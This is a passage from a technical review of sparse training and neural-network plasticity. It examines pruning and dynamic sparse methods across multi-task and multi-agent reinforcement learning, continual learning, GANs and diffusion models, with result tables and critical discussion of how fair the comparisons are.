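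Although all this makes plasticity loss seem likely, training on more tasks can also keep more of a network in use. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling*, trained SAC on MetaWorld, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as closing a door or picking up an object. Larger networks trained on 10 tasks had more dormant neurons than smaller ones, but still succeeded more often. When trained on 50 tasks, even the largest networks had almost no dormant neurons.

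### Three ways to share a network

Todorov and colleagues tested GMP and SET on three multi-task designs. In all three, convolutional layers process what the agent sees, and each task has its own set of output layers, called a head.

The simplest design is a shared trunk, in which every task uses the same convolutional layers. The second is a mixture of experts, which has two to four sets of these layers, called experts. For each task, the network learns how much weight to give each expert's output. All the experts run for every input, so the design doesn't save computation.

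Experts can end up learning nearly the same features, which wastes the extra layers. The third design, MOORE, prevents this. Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo (2023), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Orthogonal Experts*, make the experts' outputs orthogonal, or at right angles to one another. If expert $k$ produces the list of numbers $u_k$, MOORE replaces it with

$$v_k = u_k - \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \frac{v_i \cdot u_k}{v_i \cdot v_i}\, v_i$$

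which removes everything that the earlier experts already express. If the first expert produces (1, 0) and the second (2, 1), the second becomes (0, 1). On a set of seven tasks, MOORE with four experts did about as well as an ordinary mixture with eight.

### Pruning in small mazes

Todorov and colleagues trained these networks with PPO on MiniGrid, a collection of small grid mazes in which the agent sees only nearby squares. In the three-task set, the agent must pass through a gap in a strip of lava, open two doors in the right order, and remember an object to find its match. The larger sets add tasks such as unlocking a door with a key and crossing a chain of rooms.

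Each agent trained for 400,000 steps, with 30 runs per setting. GMP pruned the networks to 95% sparsity between 5% and 80% of the way through training, and SET kept the fully connected layers at 95% sparsity throughout. A score of 1 means solving every task by the shortest route. These are the scores on five tasks, averaged over the middle half of the results, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Treatment | Shared trunk | Mixture of experts | MOORE |
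|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.65 (0.61–0.71) | 0.77 (0.70–0.82) | 0.84 (0.81–0.85) |
| GMP | 0.81 (0.75–0.86) | 0.84 (0.78–0.86) | 0.85 (0.80–0.87) |
| SET | 0.80 (0.75–0.84) | 0.79 (0.72–0.85) | 0.78 (0.72–0.83) |
| ReDo | 0.83 (0.78–0.84) | 0.82 (0.81–0.85) | 0.82 (0.78–0.84) |
| Reset | 0.80 (0.74–0.84) | 0.78 (0.73–0.83) | 0.75 (0.71–0.79) |
| Weight decay | 0.75 (0.66–0.82) | 0.78 (0.70–0.85) | 0.82 (0.76–0.87) |
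| Layer normalisation | 0.33 (0.25–0.40) | 0.34 (0.29–0.40) | 0.60 (0.53–0.65) |

Sparsity helped the shared trunk most. On five tasks, GMP and SET also beat PPO agents that each trained on a single task for the full 400,000 steps. But ReDo helped the shared trunk just as much, and a dense MOORE network scored higher than a pruned shared trunk. GMP barely changed MOORE's score, and SET lowered it.

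The results for the other two sets were similar but mostly less clear. With three tasks, the shared trunk scored 0.70 (0.60–0.76) when dense, 0.77 (0.73–0.80) with GMP and 0.76 (0.74–0.77) with SET. With seven tasks, it scored 0.72 (0.69–0.75) when dense, 0.76 (0.70–0.80) with GMP and 0.80 (0.77–0.84) with SET. GMP also raised the seven-task score of MOORE, the mixture of experts, from 0.80 (0.75–0.84) to 0.87 (0.83–0.88). SET lowered MOORE's score on all three sets.

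GMP and SET had higher averages than dense training in all 12 comparisons across the shared trunk and the mixture of experts. The intervals were separate in only three, all with the shared trunk. Many of the individual gains are therefore uncertain, although overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference and 12 results in the same direction are unlikely to be pure chance.

Tuning may also explain part of the largest gain. Todorov and colleagues chose the settings for GMP, SET, ReDo, Reset and weight decay using the shared trunk on five tasks, while the dense agent's settings came mostly from Hendawy and colleagues. GMP gained 0.16 over dense training in that case but only 0.04 on seven tasks. The comparison with ReDo is fairer because both methods were tuned on the same five tasks.

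The experiments included neither a small dense network nor a fixed random mask, so they can't show whether the benefit came from having fewer weights or from how GMP and SET chose them. A preliminary test included lottery tickets, which did worse than GMP and SET.

According to the published settings, SET thinned only fully connected layers, so the shared convolutional trunk stayed dense. The tasks still shared every connection in the trunk, so SET's benefit can't come from giving them different ones there. GMP did prune the trunk, but Todorov and colleagues didn't measure gradient interference between tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether pruning reduced it.

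### Dormancy, rank and the Fisher trace

They did track dormant neurons, the effective rank of the shared features, and the trace of the Fisher information matrix. The Fisher trace measures how sensitive the agent's choices are to small changes in its weights. If $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that the actor chooses action $a$ in situation $s$, the trace is

$$\text{Tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a \sim \pi}\Big[\big\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a|s)\big\|^2\Big]$$

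where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over situations and the actions the actor takes in them. Todorov and colleagues interpret a low, stable value as a sign of a flat minimum, where small changes to the weights matter little.

In the shared trunk and the mixture of experts, the two sparse methods had different effects:

| Indicator | GMP | SET |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant neurons | Fewer than dense, mainly in the actor | Very few in both actor and critic |
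| Effective rank | Generally higher or more stable than dense | Highest of the methods compared |
| Fisher trace | Rises to a peak, then falls | Low and stable throughout |

A low Fisher trace can have other causes, though. For example, suppose an actor with two actions and one weight $w$ picks the first action with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-wx})$ for input $x$. Its trace is $p(1-p)x^2$. With $x = 1$, this is 0.25 when the actions are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has probability 0.99, so the trace can fall simply because the actor has come to favor one action. Pruning may also lower the trace directly, as it lowers the weight norm, if the calculation leaves out masked weights.

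The indicators also don't match the scores consistently. Weight decay raised the shared trunk's five-task score by 0.10 but left its indicators close to the dense network's. PCGrad, which removes the conflicting parts of tasks' gradients, also improved the score without clearly improving the indicators. Adding either method to GMP gave no further gain.

By contrast, layer normalisation left very few dormant neurons and often a low Fisher trace, but the effective rank collapsed and the scores were the worst in the study. Todorov and colleagues suggest that layer normalisation blurs the differences between tasks. In MOORE, SET reduced dormancy but still lowered the score. Having few dormant neurons was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good multi-task performance in these experiments. A collapse in effective rank seems to be a better warning sign. Effective rank also fell sharply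 when GMP pruned MOORE to 99% sparsity, and the agent's returns dropped late in training.

These runs were short and had all the tasks present from the start, so a better score could mean that the network stayed able to learn, or just that it learned faster or shared features better across tasks.

### Pruning only the actor

Todorov and colleagues also trained SAC on ten MetaWorld tasks for 20 million steps, with ten runs per setting. The actor and critics had three hidden layers of 400 neurons and a separate head for each task. GMP again pruned to 95% sparsity:

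| What GMP pruned | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 67–75% |
| Actor and critics | 75% | 73–78% |
| Actor only | 81% | 77–83% |

Pruning only the actor clearly beat dense training. It also reduced the number of dormant neurons in the actor and raised the actor's effective rank. The critics had almost no dormant neurons even when dense. The Fisher trace fluctuated too much to show a pattern.

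Pruning probably removed capacity that the MetaWorld critics needed, with no dormancy problem to fix. Each critic had to estimate values for ten tasks. It has 320,000 connections between its hidden layers, and 95% sparsity leaves 16,000, or 1,600 per task. The harm from pruning seems to conflict with the single-task results, where Ma and colleagues found that large critics had the worst plasticity problems, but the MetaWorld critics were far smaller than theirs, which had up to 139 million weights.

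McLean and colleagues' results support this explanation. They started with an actor and critics 1,024 neurons wide, then cut one or the other to 400 or 200. Success fell substantially when they narrowed the critics but hardly changed when they narrowed the actor. Graesser and colleagues had found the same difference in single tasks.

A narrow actor only matched the wide one, whereas a pruned actor beat the dense one by 8 points. Pruning may therefore do more than remove spare weights, although the two experiments started from different sizes. Comparing the pruned actor with a small dense one in the same agent would test this directly. Pruning only the critics would also test whether global pruning harmed them.

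### A separate mask for each task

GMP and SET normally use one mask for all tasks. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Discovering Neural Pathways* (Arnob, Ohib and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each task its own mask over a shared set of weights. Each mask keeps 5% of the connections, and two tasks interfere only where their masks overlap.

To choose a mask, they score each weight $w_q$ by

$$S_q = \left|\,w_q \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_q}\right|$$

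which estimates how strongly removing the weight would affect the training error $L$. They calculate the scores from the agent's latest experience, average several of them, and keep the highest. The mask changes after each episode during a short warm-up and then stays fixed. In a single-task test, masks that kept changing made the results vary much more between runs.

On ten MetaWorld tasks, the method succeeded 77% of the time, against 49% for a dense SAC agent and 72% for PCGrad. CARE, which uses a language model to interpret task descriptions, reached 84%. The dense agent scored low partly because training was short. The 10,000-step warm-up was 0.5% of the run, which implies about 2 million steps in total, a tenth as many as Todorov and colleagues used. The 28-point gain over the dense agent therefore may not last in a longer run.

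The masks also overlapped considerably. Two random 5% masks would share only about 5% of their connections, so the tasks seem to have needed some of the same weights. Arnob and colleagues allowed the masks to overlap, so tasks could share useful weights.

A test on recorded data helps separate the effect of the masks from the effect of giving tasks some weights of their own. With BCQ, an algorithm that learns from fixed data, separate masks gave 100% success, compared with 81.5% for a fully shared dense network and 95.9% for a dense network with separate heads. Separate heads therefore achieved most of the gain without sparsity, although the masks needed far fewer connections per task.

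### Several agents learning together

Multi-agent learning adds another source of change because each agent's situation depends on what the others do, and the others are also learning. In QMIX, a method for cooperating agents, each agent has its own value network, and a mixing network combines the agents' estimates into one value for the team.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Based Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparse Training*, tested sparse versions of QMIX and two related methods, WQMIX and RES, on four battles in the video game StarCraft II. These are average win rates as a percentage of the dense agents', at average sparsities of about 90%:

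| Network | QMIX | WQMIX | RES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense | 77.1 | 77.4 | 93.2 |
| Static sparse | 59.7 | 66.1 | 79.1 |
| SET | 73.2 | 70.9 | 81.1 |
| RigL | 64.6 | 69.0 | 78.5 |
| RLx2 | 29.8 | 74.7 | 87.7 |
| MAST | 98.9 | 98.1 | 100.6 |

SET and RigL did worse on average than small dense networks with the same number of weights, the opposite of what Graesser and colleagues found for single agents. MAST, Hu and colleagues' method, moves connections as RigL does but changes how the agents learn. Its targets average over different numbers of reward steps, and it replaces the maximum in the target with a softer version that reduces overestimated values. It also takes a quarter of each training batch from a second, small buffer of recent experience. In one battle, adding this buffer made sparse QMIX more stable but didn't help dense QMIX.

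As with RLx2 in single-agent tasks, better targets and data raised sparse networks from failure to near-dense performance. The comparison favours MAST, because Hu and colleagues chose the highest sparsities at which it still performed well. In one battle, they retrained a network with MAST's final mask fixed, and it did about as well as MAST. A random fixed mask did much worse. The choice of connections therefore mattered in that battle, but the connections didn't have to keep changing once MAST had found good ones.

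Dense multi-agent networks can develop dormant neurons too. Qin, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Value Factorization*, found that these neurons build up in the mixing network and harm learning. We can't tell from MAST's win rates whether sparsity helps with this, since on average they only match those of dense agents.

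## Learning one task after another

In continual learning, tasks arrive one after another, often with no last task, and data from earlier tasks may no longer be available, whereas a multi-task agent practises all its tasks in the same run. GMP suits continual learning badly because it only removes connections and stops at a preset point in training. If it were restarted for every new task and removed 20% of the remaining connections each time, only about 1% would be left after twenty tasks. SET can run indefinitely, but it drops weak connections without checking whether they still matter for earlier tasks.

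How much this matters depends on whether the aim is to remember old tasks, which means keeping weights as they are, or to learn new ones, which means changing them. *Hard ASH* (2024), a paper on networks with sparse activations, gives the extreme example of cutting the learning rate almost to zero after the early tasks, which would preserve them perfectly but prevent the network from learning anything new. Most research on sparse training in continual learning has been about forgetting.

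### Reserving connections for each task

PackNet, which Arun Mallya and Svetlana Lazebnik introduced in 2018, prunes the least important weights after each task, then retrains the remaining weights and freezes them. It then trains the pruned connections on the next task. PackNet stores a separate mask for each task, so using it requires knowing which task each image belongs to.

*SpaceNet* (Sokar, Mocanu and Pechenizkiy, 2020) removed that requirement with a method related to SET. For each task, SpaceNet places random connections between a limited set of neurons. After every epoch, it drops the connections that have contributed least to changes in the error and grows new ones between the most important neurons. This gradually concentrates the task in a few neurons. When the task ends, SpaceNet freezes its connections and reserves its most important neurons, so later tasks can't add connections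 into them.

The main test was split MNIST, in which a network learns the ten digits two at a time and must then tell all ten apart. SpaceNet reached an average accuracy of 75.5%, compared with 61.3% for the same method with fixed connections. A well-known method that penalises changes to important weights reached 20.0%, because the network could still recognise only the last pair of digits. Replaying old data gave up to 94.6%, and SpaceNet with replay reached 95.1%.

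SpaceNet eventually runs out of free neurons. In this test, each hidden layer had 400 neurons, and every task started with 80 free ones and reserved 40. At these settings, only 40 free neurons per layer would remain for a tenth task.

Yildirim, Gok Yildirim and colleagues (2023) reached the same limit in *Continual Learning with Dynamic Sparse Training*. They split CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, into a sequence of tasks and gave each task its own mask over a shared ResNet-18. Each task could use the frozen connections of earlier tasks but train only unassigned ones. At 80% sparsity, each task uses a fifth of the connections, so five tasks would fill the network if they shared none. With sharing, the network had room for 7 tasks when all layers were equally sparse, and for 13 with ERK, the rule that keeps small layers denser.

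The best way to choose connections depended on the sparsity. These are average accuracies after ten tasks:

| Starting mask and growth | 80% sparsity | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, random growth | 58.0% | 75.1% | 74.4% |
| Uniform, gradient growth | 63.3% | 76.6% | 75.6% |
| ERK, random growth (as in SET) | 74.6% | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| ERK, gradient growth (as in RigL) | 70.6% | 74.7% | 74.8% |

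SET's combination was the best of the four at 80% sparsity and the worst at 95%. ERK may do well at 80% because it uses a smaller share of the connections in large layers, which therefore fill up later. This is more likely than Yildirim and colleagues' explanation that ERK uses the connections in narrow layers sparingly, since by their own formula it keeps a larger share of the connections in small layers.

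These networks forget almost nothing because their old weights can't change. They stop learning when they run out of free connections, which is a loss of capacity rather than of plasticity.

### Missing tests of GMP and SET

Plasticity benchmarks measure how well a network learns its current task, not how well it remembers old ones. In permuted MNIST, each task shuffles the pixels of every digit image into a new order. Other common benchmarks are Lyle and colleagues' random-label test and Continual ImageNet, a sequence of two-class problems. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports that ordinary networks lost plasticity over 800 permuted MNIST tasks. The loss was worst in small networks, though even the largest showed some. Sparse networks would be at a disadvantage if the loss depends on the number of weights, but less so if it depends on the number of neurons,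 since GMP and SET leave the neurons in place.

Nobody seems to have published results for standard GMP or SET on these benchmarks. In *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025) suggest, as future work, training a sparse network while maintaining its plasticity. The closest test of SET is probably by Grooten and colleagues, whose sparse agents recovered faster than dense ones when the order of their inputs changed. *Hard ASH* concludes from a permuted MNIST experiment that sparse activations alone don't preserve plasticity, but this is only weak evidence about sparse connections.

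### Resetting weights or whole neurons

The methods most similar to SET in plasticity research keep the network dense. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* proposes continual backpropagation, which regularly replaces a few of the least useful neurons. Like ReDo, it gives each new neuron random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. It then exempts the new neuron from replacement for a while so that it has time to become useful.

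Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues moved this idea from neurons to single weights, which brings it much closer to SET. Their method, selective weight reinitialisation, repeats three steps at regular intervals:

1. Rank the weights in each layer, either by size or by size times gradient.
2. Select a fixed fraction from the bottom of the ranking, as SET does, or every weight that falls below a threshold, as ReDo does with neurons.
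3. Give the selected weights new random values, or set them to the average starting value, which is usually zero.

Unlike SET, which adds new connections in different places, this method resets weights where they are. Resetting an already tiny weight to zero therefore changes very little, unlike replacing it with a new random value.

On permuted MNIST, resetting weights preserved plasticity better than continual backpropagation and ReDo, which reset whole neurons, when layers had few neurons or when the network used layer normalisation. In larger networks without layer normalisation, resetting weights and resetting neurons worked equally well. The result for small layers makes sense because replacing one neuron out of ten disturbs a network far more than replacing one out of a thousand.

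In a harder test, a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 as new classes were added over time. No method did particularly well until Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues changed how layer normalisation represents its learned adjustment. Resetting weights then worked best but didn't fully solve the problem.

These results are encouraging for SET because they show that replacing weak weights can be enough to keep a network learning, but they don't show that the network can also keep learning without most of its connections.

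### Adding neurons compared with removing them

Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity*, compared growth with pruning, but they added and removed whole neurons. Their growing network starts with a small share of its neurons and activates more over several cycles. Their pruned network starts with all its neurons and loses those with the smallest average weights. After each pruning, Lillo and Cheney rewind the surviving weights to their starting values, which GMP doesn't do.

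The main experiment trained a small convolutional network on all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 at once, with changes only in the fully connected layers. The table gives accuracy at the end of the run, the average over the five cycles, and accuracy after retraining the final network from scratch:

| Share of weights kept | Growth, end | Pruning, end | Growth, average | Pruning, average | Growth, retrained | Pruning, retrained |
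|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.3% | 47.9% | 47.3% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| 30% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 47.9% | 48.7% | 51.6% | 51.6% |
| 40% | 53.6% | 50.0% | 48.3% | 48.9% | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| 50% | 54.3% | 50.2% | 49.0% | 49.0% | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The dense network finished at 49.7%, with an average of 48.1%.

Growth was weaker only when results were averaged over training and the network kept 20% to 40% of the weights, although the paper's abstract describes it as weaker over the course of training. By the end of the run, growth was about four points ahead at every size. The average puts growth at a disadvantage because a growing network has few neurons in the early cycles. After retraining, the two methods were practically equal, so growth didn't find a better set of neurons.

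Rewinding may explain part of growth's lead at the end, because it reset the pruned network's surviving weights to their starting values late in the run, when the learning rate was already much lower. Lillo and Cheney tested pruning without rewinding only in a different network, a ResNet. Leaving out rewinding changed the final accuracy there by 0.03 points, but growth had no lead in that network.

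### Active neurons with weak gradients

From the start, the new neurons were about as active as the older ones, or more so, but they received gradients only a fraction as large. This didn't depend on how Lillo and Cheney chose the neurons. With half the weights, accuracy was 54.1% when they picked neurons by gradient and 54.3% when they picked them by activity.

The way gradients travel backwards suggests a reason. The error signal at neuron $j$ is

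$$\delta_j = \phi'(z_j)\sum_k w_{kj}\,\delta_k$$

where $z_j$ is the neuron's total input, $\phi'$ is the slope of its activation function and $w_{kj}$ is its outgoing weight to neuron $k$ in the next layer. A new neuron's outgoing weights still have their random starting values. If training has made the older neurons' outgoing weights larger or more useful, the older neurons get a stronger signal. Continual backpropagation is an extreme case. Its new neurons have outgoing weights of zero, so their incoming weights can't learn at all until the outgoing ones have grown.

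SET may largely avoid this problem. When it grows a connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, the gradient of the new weight is $a_i\delta_j$, where $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$. The gradient doesn't depend on the new weight, so a connection between two well-established neurons can receive a normal gradient immediately. New connections in SET have other difficulties, such as missing optimiser state and too little time to grow.

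The grown network still finished ahead despite weak gradients in its new neurons. Lillo and Cheney tried several remedies, including higher learning rates for new neurons and optimiser state copied from an older neuron. Across these experiments, stronger gradients in new neurons were, if anything, associated with slightly lower final accuracy. Another remedy was a leaky activation function, which passes a gradient for negative inputs too. It lowered accuracy on the current task but helped the network learn a changed task faster.

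### Where the new neurons go

To measure that ability to relearn, Lillo and Cheney took trained ResNets, swapped the class labels around and trained each network for another 2,400 steps. In a ResNet the units they added or removed were either neurons in the classifier at the end or channels in the convolutional layers. Half of the units in the edited layers remained. These are the accuracies after relearning, compared with 51.3% for the dense network:

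| Part of the network edited | Growth | Pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 50.7% | 50.6% |
| Last convolutional stage | 46.6% | 48.5% |
| Last two stages | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| All three stages | 41.9% | 46.2% |

Growth in the classifier made relearning faster. After 500 steps, the grown network had reached roughly 25% accuracy, the dense one 19% and the pruned one 16%, although all three ended close together. The network grown throughout its convolutional layers ended more than four points behind the pruned one. These two networks had performed about equally before the labels changed, at 58.5% and 58.0%, so their accuracy on the current task did not indicate that one would relearn less well.

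The gap to the dense network is harder to interpret because the edited networks have fewer channels, and a fresh network of the same size might also have scored below 51.3%.

Effective rank was only a partial guide to how well a network relearned. When all stages changed, the grown network had a lower effective rank than the pruned one and relearned worse. But the network with growth in the classifier relearned fastest, even though its effective rank was also lower than the dense network's (0.52 of the maximum, compared with 0.59).

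### Pruning on the plasticity benchmarks

Lillo and Cheney then ran the same methods on long sequences of tasks. In 5+1 CIFAR, tasks with five classes alternate with tasks that have only one, and the scores cover the five-class tasks. Split CIFAR-100 adds five classes at a time and gives the network longer to learn them. The figures are average accuracies during training, with half of the weights or units kept in the edited layers:

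| Benchmark | Dense | Pruning | Growth | Growth, leaky activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 81.5% | 86.9% | 75.7% | 81.3% |
| Random-label MNIST | 48.7% | 95.1% | 23.2% | 85.9% |
| Random-label CIFAR-10 | 57.5% | 98.1% | 15.4% | 97.1% |
| 5+1 CIFAR | 18.7% | 75.5% | 34.4% | 67.9% |
| Continual ImageNet | 72.6% | 94.5% | 71.3% | 84.2% |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 28.5% | 24.7% | 26.0% | 37.8% |

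These numbers are weak evidence that sparsity itself helps, even though pruning does very well here. Rewinding by itself could restore plasticity, much as Reset does. The comparison doesn't include a dense network with the same rewinding, which would show how much of the gain comes from having fewer neurons. The dense network it does include also had a fixed learning rate on each benchmark, while the other methods used the best of three.

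Dead ReLUs probably cause much of the dense network's poor accuracy. In a separate comparison, switching to the leaky activation function raised the dense network's accuracy by 67 points on random-label CIFAR-10 and by 57 on random-label MNIST, with no change to its structure. Accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 rose by 10.8 points, which would bring the dense network roughly level with the best growing network.

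In the ResNet experiments, splitting the same growth into 20 steps instead of 5 lowered average accuracy, especially when all the convolutional stages grew. SET's connections also did badly when the mask was updated too often, so both neurons and connections seem to need time before the next change.

### Networks that keep replacing neurons

*Plasticity of Growing and Elastic Neural Networks in Online Continual Learning* (Kong and Sutton, 2026) studies networks that never stop growing. The networks start with no hidden neurons and receive permuted MNIST one image at a time. In the simplest setting, they gain one hidden neuron per task, connected to the pixels and to all earlier hidden neurons.

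In one version, a neuron's incoming weights freeze once the next neuron is added. This network lost plasticity, probably because each new task had to use features learned for old ones. Methods that protect old tasks by freezing weights, such as PackNet, may have the same problem when tasks have little in common. When Kong and Sutton left all the weights trainable, accuracy stayed high, while the accuracy of a fixed network with three hidden layers of 200 neurons peaked early and then declined.

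The share of dead neurons in the growing network kept rising even though it still learned well, so a high share may do little harm as long as enough live neurons remain. To save space, an elastic version starts each task by removing neurons that output zero on a random 5% of the task's images. Its share of dead neurons stayed near zero, its accuracy stayed high and its size levelled off. The results were similar with pictures of clothing instead of digits.

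Growth and freezing can also work together in some settings. France and Daescu (2026), in *Grow-Prune-Freeze Networks*, combined them to train an agent to follow an odour to its source, and the agent succeeded in 94% of new trials. This success rate covers only one kind of task, so it doesn't measure plasticity.

Jin and Li (2026), in *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks*, let neurons divide or die under a fixed budget. Every 100 updates, the budget passes backwards from the output layer. Each neuron hands its share $\sigma_j$ down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much it uses them, so neuron $i$ receives

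$$n_i = \sum_j \sigma_j\,\frac{\bar a_i\,|W_{ij}|}{\sum_k \bar a_k\,|W_{kj}|}$$

where $\bar a_i$ is its average activity and $W_{ij}$ its weight to neuron $j$. If three neurons contribute 6, 3 and 1 to the input of a neuron with a share of 1, they receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from it. A neuron whose smoothed share stays too low dies, and one with a high share can divide. Because every layer receives the same total, a neuron can gain only what others in its layer lose.

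They trained networks with Adam on 800 permuted MNIST tasks. One control had the same number of births and deaths at the same times but chose the neurons at random:

| Network | First 20 tasks | Last 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons chosen by the budget | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Neurons chosen at random | 93.8% | 92.8% |
| Fixed, similar size | 94.2% | 91.1% |
| Fixed, original width | 93.1% | 88.6% |

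Replacing randomly chosen neurons reduced the decline, and using the budget to choose which neurons to replace prevented it. After 200 tasks, the network reached 94.5% when new neurons started with fresh random incoming weights and 90.8% when each was a noisy copy of its parent. SET similarly chooses which connections to drop and adds new ones at random.

The benefit depended on the optimiser and the tasks. With plain gradient descent, Jin and Li's method started 2.1 points behind the larger fixed network on the permuted digits and finished 2.3 points ahead. Random replacement did far worse than any other method. On another sequence, in which old material kept returning, Jin and Li's method beat fixed networks of similar size by 0.8 to 1.6 points with Adam, but matched them or did slightly worse with plain gradient descent. In a related experiment, Adam left 94% and 92% of neurons inactive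 in the second and third hidden layers of an ordinary network, compared with 60% and 35% for plain gradient descent. Replacing neurons may help most when the optimiser has left many of them inactive.

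## Generative models, self-supervision and language models

The largest neural networks do most of their learning without labels. Generative models learn to produce new examples that resemble their training data. Self-supervised models learn to predict a hidden part of the data from the rest, as a language model does when it predicts the next word. In these models, sparsity has mostly reduced the number of weights without improving the results. The exceptions are mainly small models and models with more weights than they needed.

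### From Boltzmann machines to feature selection

Mocanu and colleagues first tested SET on restricted Boltzmann machines, generative models with one layer of neurons for the data and one hidden layer. They scored each machine by the log-probability it gave to test examples (closer to zero is better). SET beat the dense machine on 7 of 11 datasets, and on MNIST it did so with about 2% of the weights.

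The sparse machines were also more stable, even those with fixed masks. On a DNA dataset, for example, SET levelled off at about −85, while one dense machine fell to −160 during 5,000 passes through the data.

SET also changed which inputs the machine used. On MNIST, pixels in the centre of the image, where the digits are, gained connections, while pixels at the edges lost nearly all of theirs. Mocanu and colleagues suggested using this effect to find the most important features in a dataset. In 2022, Zahra Atashgahi and colleagues did so with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. They trained it with SET and ranked the inputs by the total size of their remaining weights. This ranking can be useful even if the sparse autoencoder reproduces its input no better than a dense one. Automatic Noise Filtering relies on the same effect in reinforcement learning.

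### Keeping two networks in balance

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. Each network learns from the other, so removing connections from one affects how well the other learns. The generator learns little if the discriminator is too weak, and can't keep up if the discriminator is so strong that it learns much faster.

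Liu, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Be So Dense*, trained GANs with fixed masks at various sparsities. A dense discriminator was too strong for a very sparse generator, and a discriminator at 90% sparsity was too weak for the GAN to match its dense counterpart. Their remedy, STU-GAN, keeps moving the generator's connections during training. They report that STU-GAN, with a generator at 80% sparsity and a discriminator at 70%, beat a dense BigGAN on CIFAR-10.

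Moving the generator's connections doesn't always help, though. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Balanced Training for Sparse GANs*, found that it helped only when the discriminator was strong enough. They think it makes the generator more capable, which is no use if the generator is already ahead. To measure which network is ahead, they defined a balance ratio:

$$\text{BR} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[D(G_{\text{after}}(z))] - \mathbb{E}[D(G_{\text{before}}(z))]}{\mathbb{E}[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}[D(G_{\text{before}}(z))]}$$

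Here $D$ is the discriminator's score, $x$ is a real image, and $G_{\text{before}}(z)$ and $G_{\text{after}}(z)$ are the images the generator makes from random numbers $z$ before and after one update. Suppose real images score 1 on average and generated ones −1. If the update raises the generated images' average score to 0, the generator has closed half the gap and the ratio is 0.5. Wang and colleagues consider the generator too weak when the ratio is below about 0.3 and the discriminator too weak when it is above about 0.8.

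Their method, ADAPT, moves the generator's connections as RigL does and keeps the ratio between 0.45 and 0.55. When the ratio is too high, it adds connections to the discriminator, and when the ratio is too low, it removes some. The table shows the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images. The sparsities are the generator's:

| Training method | SNGAN, CIFAR-10 | SNGAN, STL-10 | BigGAN, CIFAR-10 | BigGAN, TinyImageNet |
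|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 10.74 | 29.71 | 8.11 | 15.43 |
| Fixed masks in both networks, 90% | 26.75 | 48.18 | 16.98 | 28.78 |
| RigL in generator, dense discriminator, 90% | 17.02 | 53.65 | 10.58 | 21.14 |
| ADAPT, 90% | 14.19 | 35.98 | 10.19 | 19.42 |
| ADAPT, 50% | 10.60 | 29.96 | 8.22 | 14.15 |

On STL-10, RigL with a dense discriminator did worse than using fixed masks in both networks, even though it had many more weights. ADAPT did much better on STL-10, but at 90% sparsity it never matched dense training on any task. At 50% sparsity, it came close to dense training on two tasks and beat it on the other two, though the lead was clear only on TinyImageNet.

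These results also cast some doubt on STU-GAN's win over BigGAN. Wang and colleagues ran a nearly identical method on CIFAR-10 with the generator at 80% sparsity. The FID was 9.11 with a dense discriminator and 9.42 with one at 80% sparsity, both worse than the dense GAN's 8.11. STU-GAN also averages weights over time, using a method adapted to connections that move during training, which may explain the difference in results.

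ADAPT's savings depend on how strong a discriminator the generator needs. For BigGAN on CIFAR-10 with a 90% sparse generator, ADAPT would need about 10% of the dense GAN's computation on hardware that skips zeros, while RigL with a dense discriminator would need 84%. The critic in an actor-critic agent has a similar role to the discriminator, and Graesser and colleagues found that giving the critic too few weights did the most harm. In a GAN, giving the discriminator too many weights can also do harm.

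### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training examples, then generates new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Training of Diffusion Models*, Oliveira, Mocanu and Leiva (2025) trained two diffusion models with sparse connections from the start: Latent Diffusion, an image generator with 274 million weights, and ChiroDiff, a much smaller model for sketches and handwriting. They compared static masks, RigL and a method closely related to SET at sparsities from 10% to 90%.

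The table gives average FIDs over three runs. The first three datasets are for Latent Diffusion and the last three for ChiroDiff:

| Dataset | Dense, with standard deviation | Best sparse model | Its sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | 32.74 ± 3.68 | 32.12 | 25% |
| LSUN-Bedrooms | 31.09 ± 12.42 | 25.12 | 10% |
| Imagenette | 123.42 ± 4.25 | 117.32 | 25% |
| QuickDraw | 29.78 ± 0.59 | 24.91 | 25% |
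| KanjiVG | 21.10 ± 0.25 | 20.32 | 50% |
| VMNIST | 44.21 ± 0.62 | 46.00 | 10% |

A sparse model outperformed the dense one on five of the six datasets, but the comparison favours sparsity. Oliveira and colleagues tried 25 combinations of method, sparsity and replacement rate for each dataset, and the table compares the best of them with a single dense setting. With Latent Diffusion, the gains are no larger than the variation between runs.

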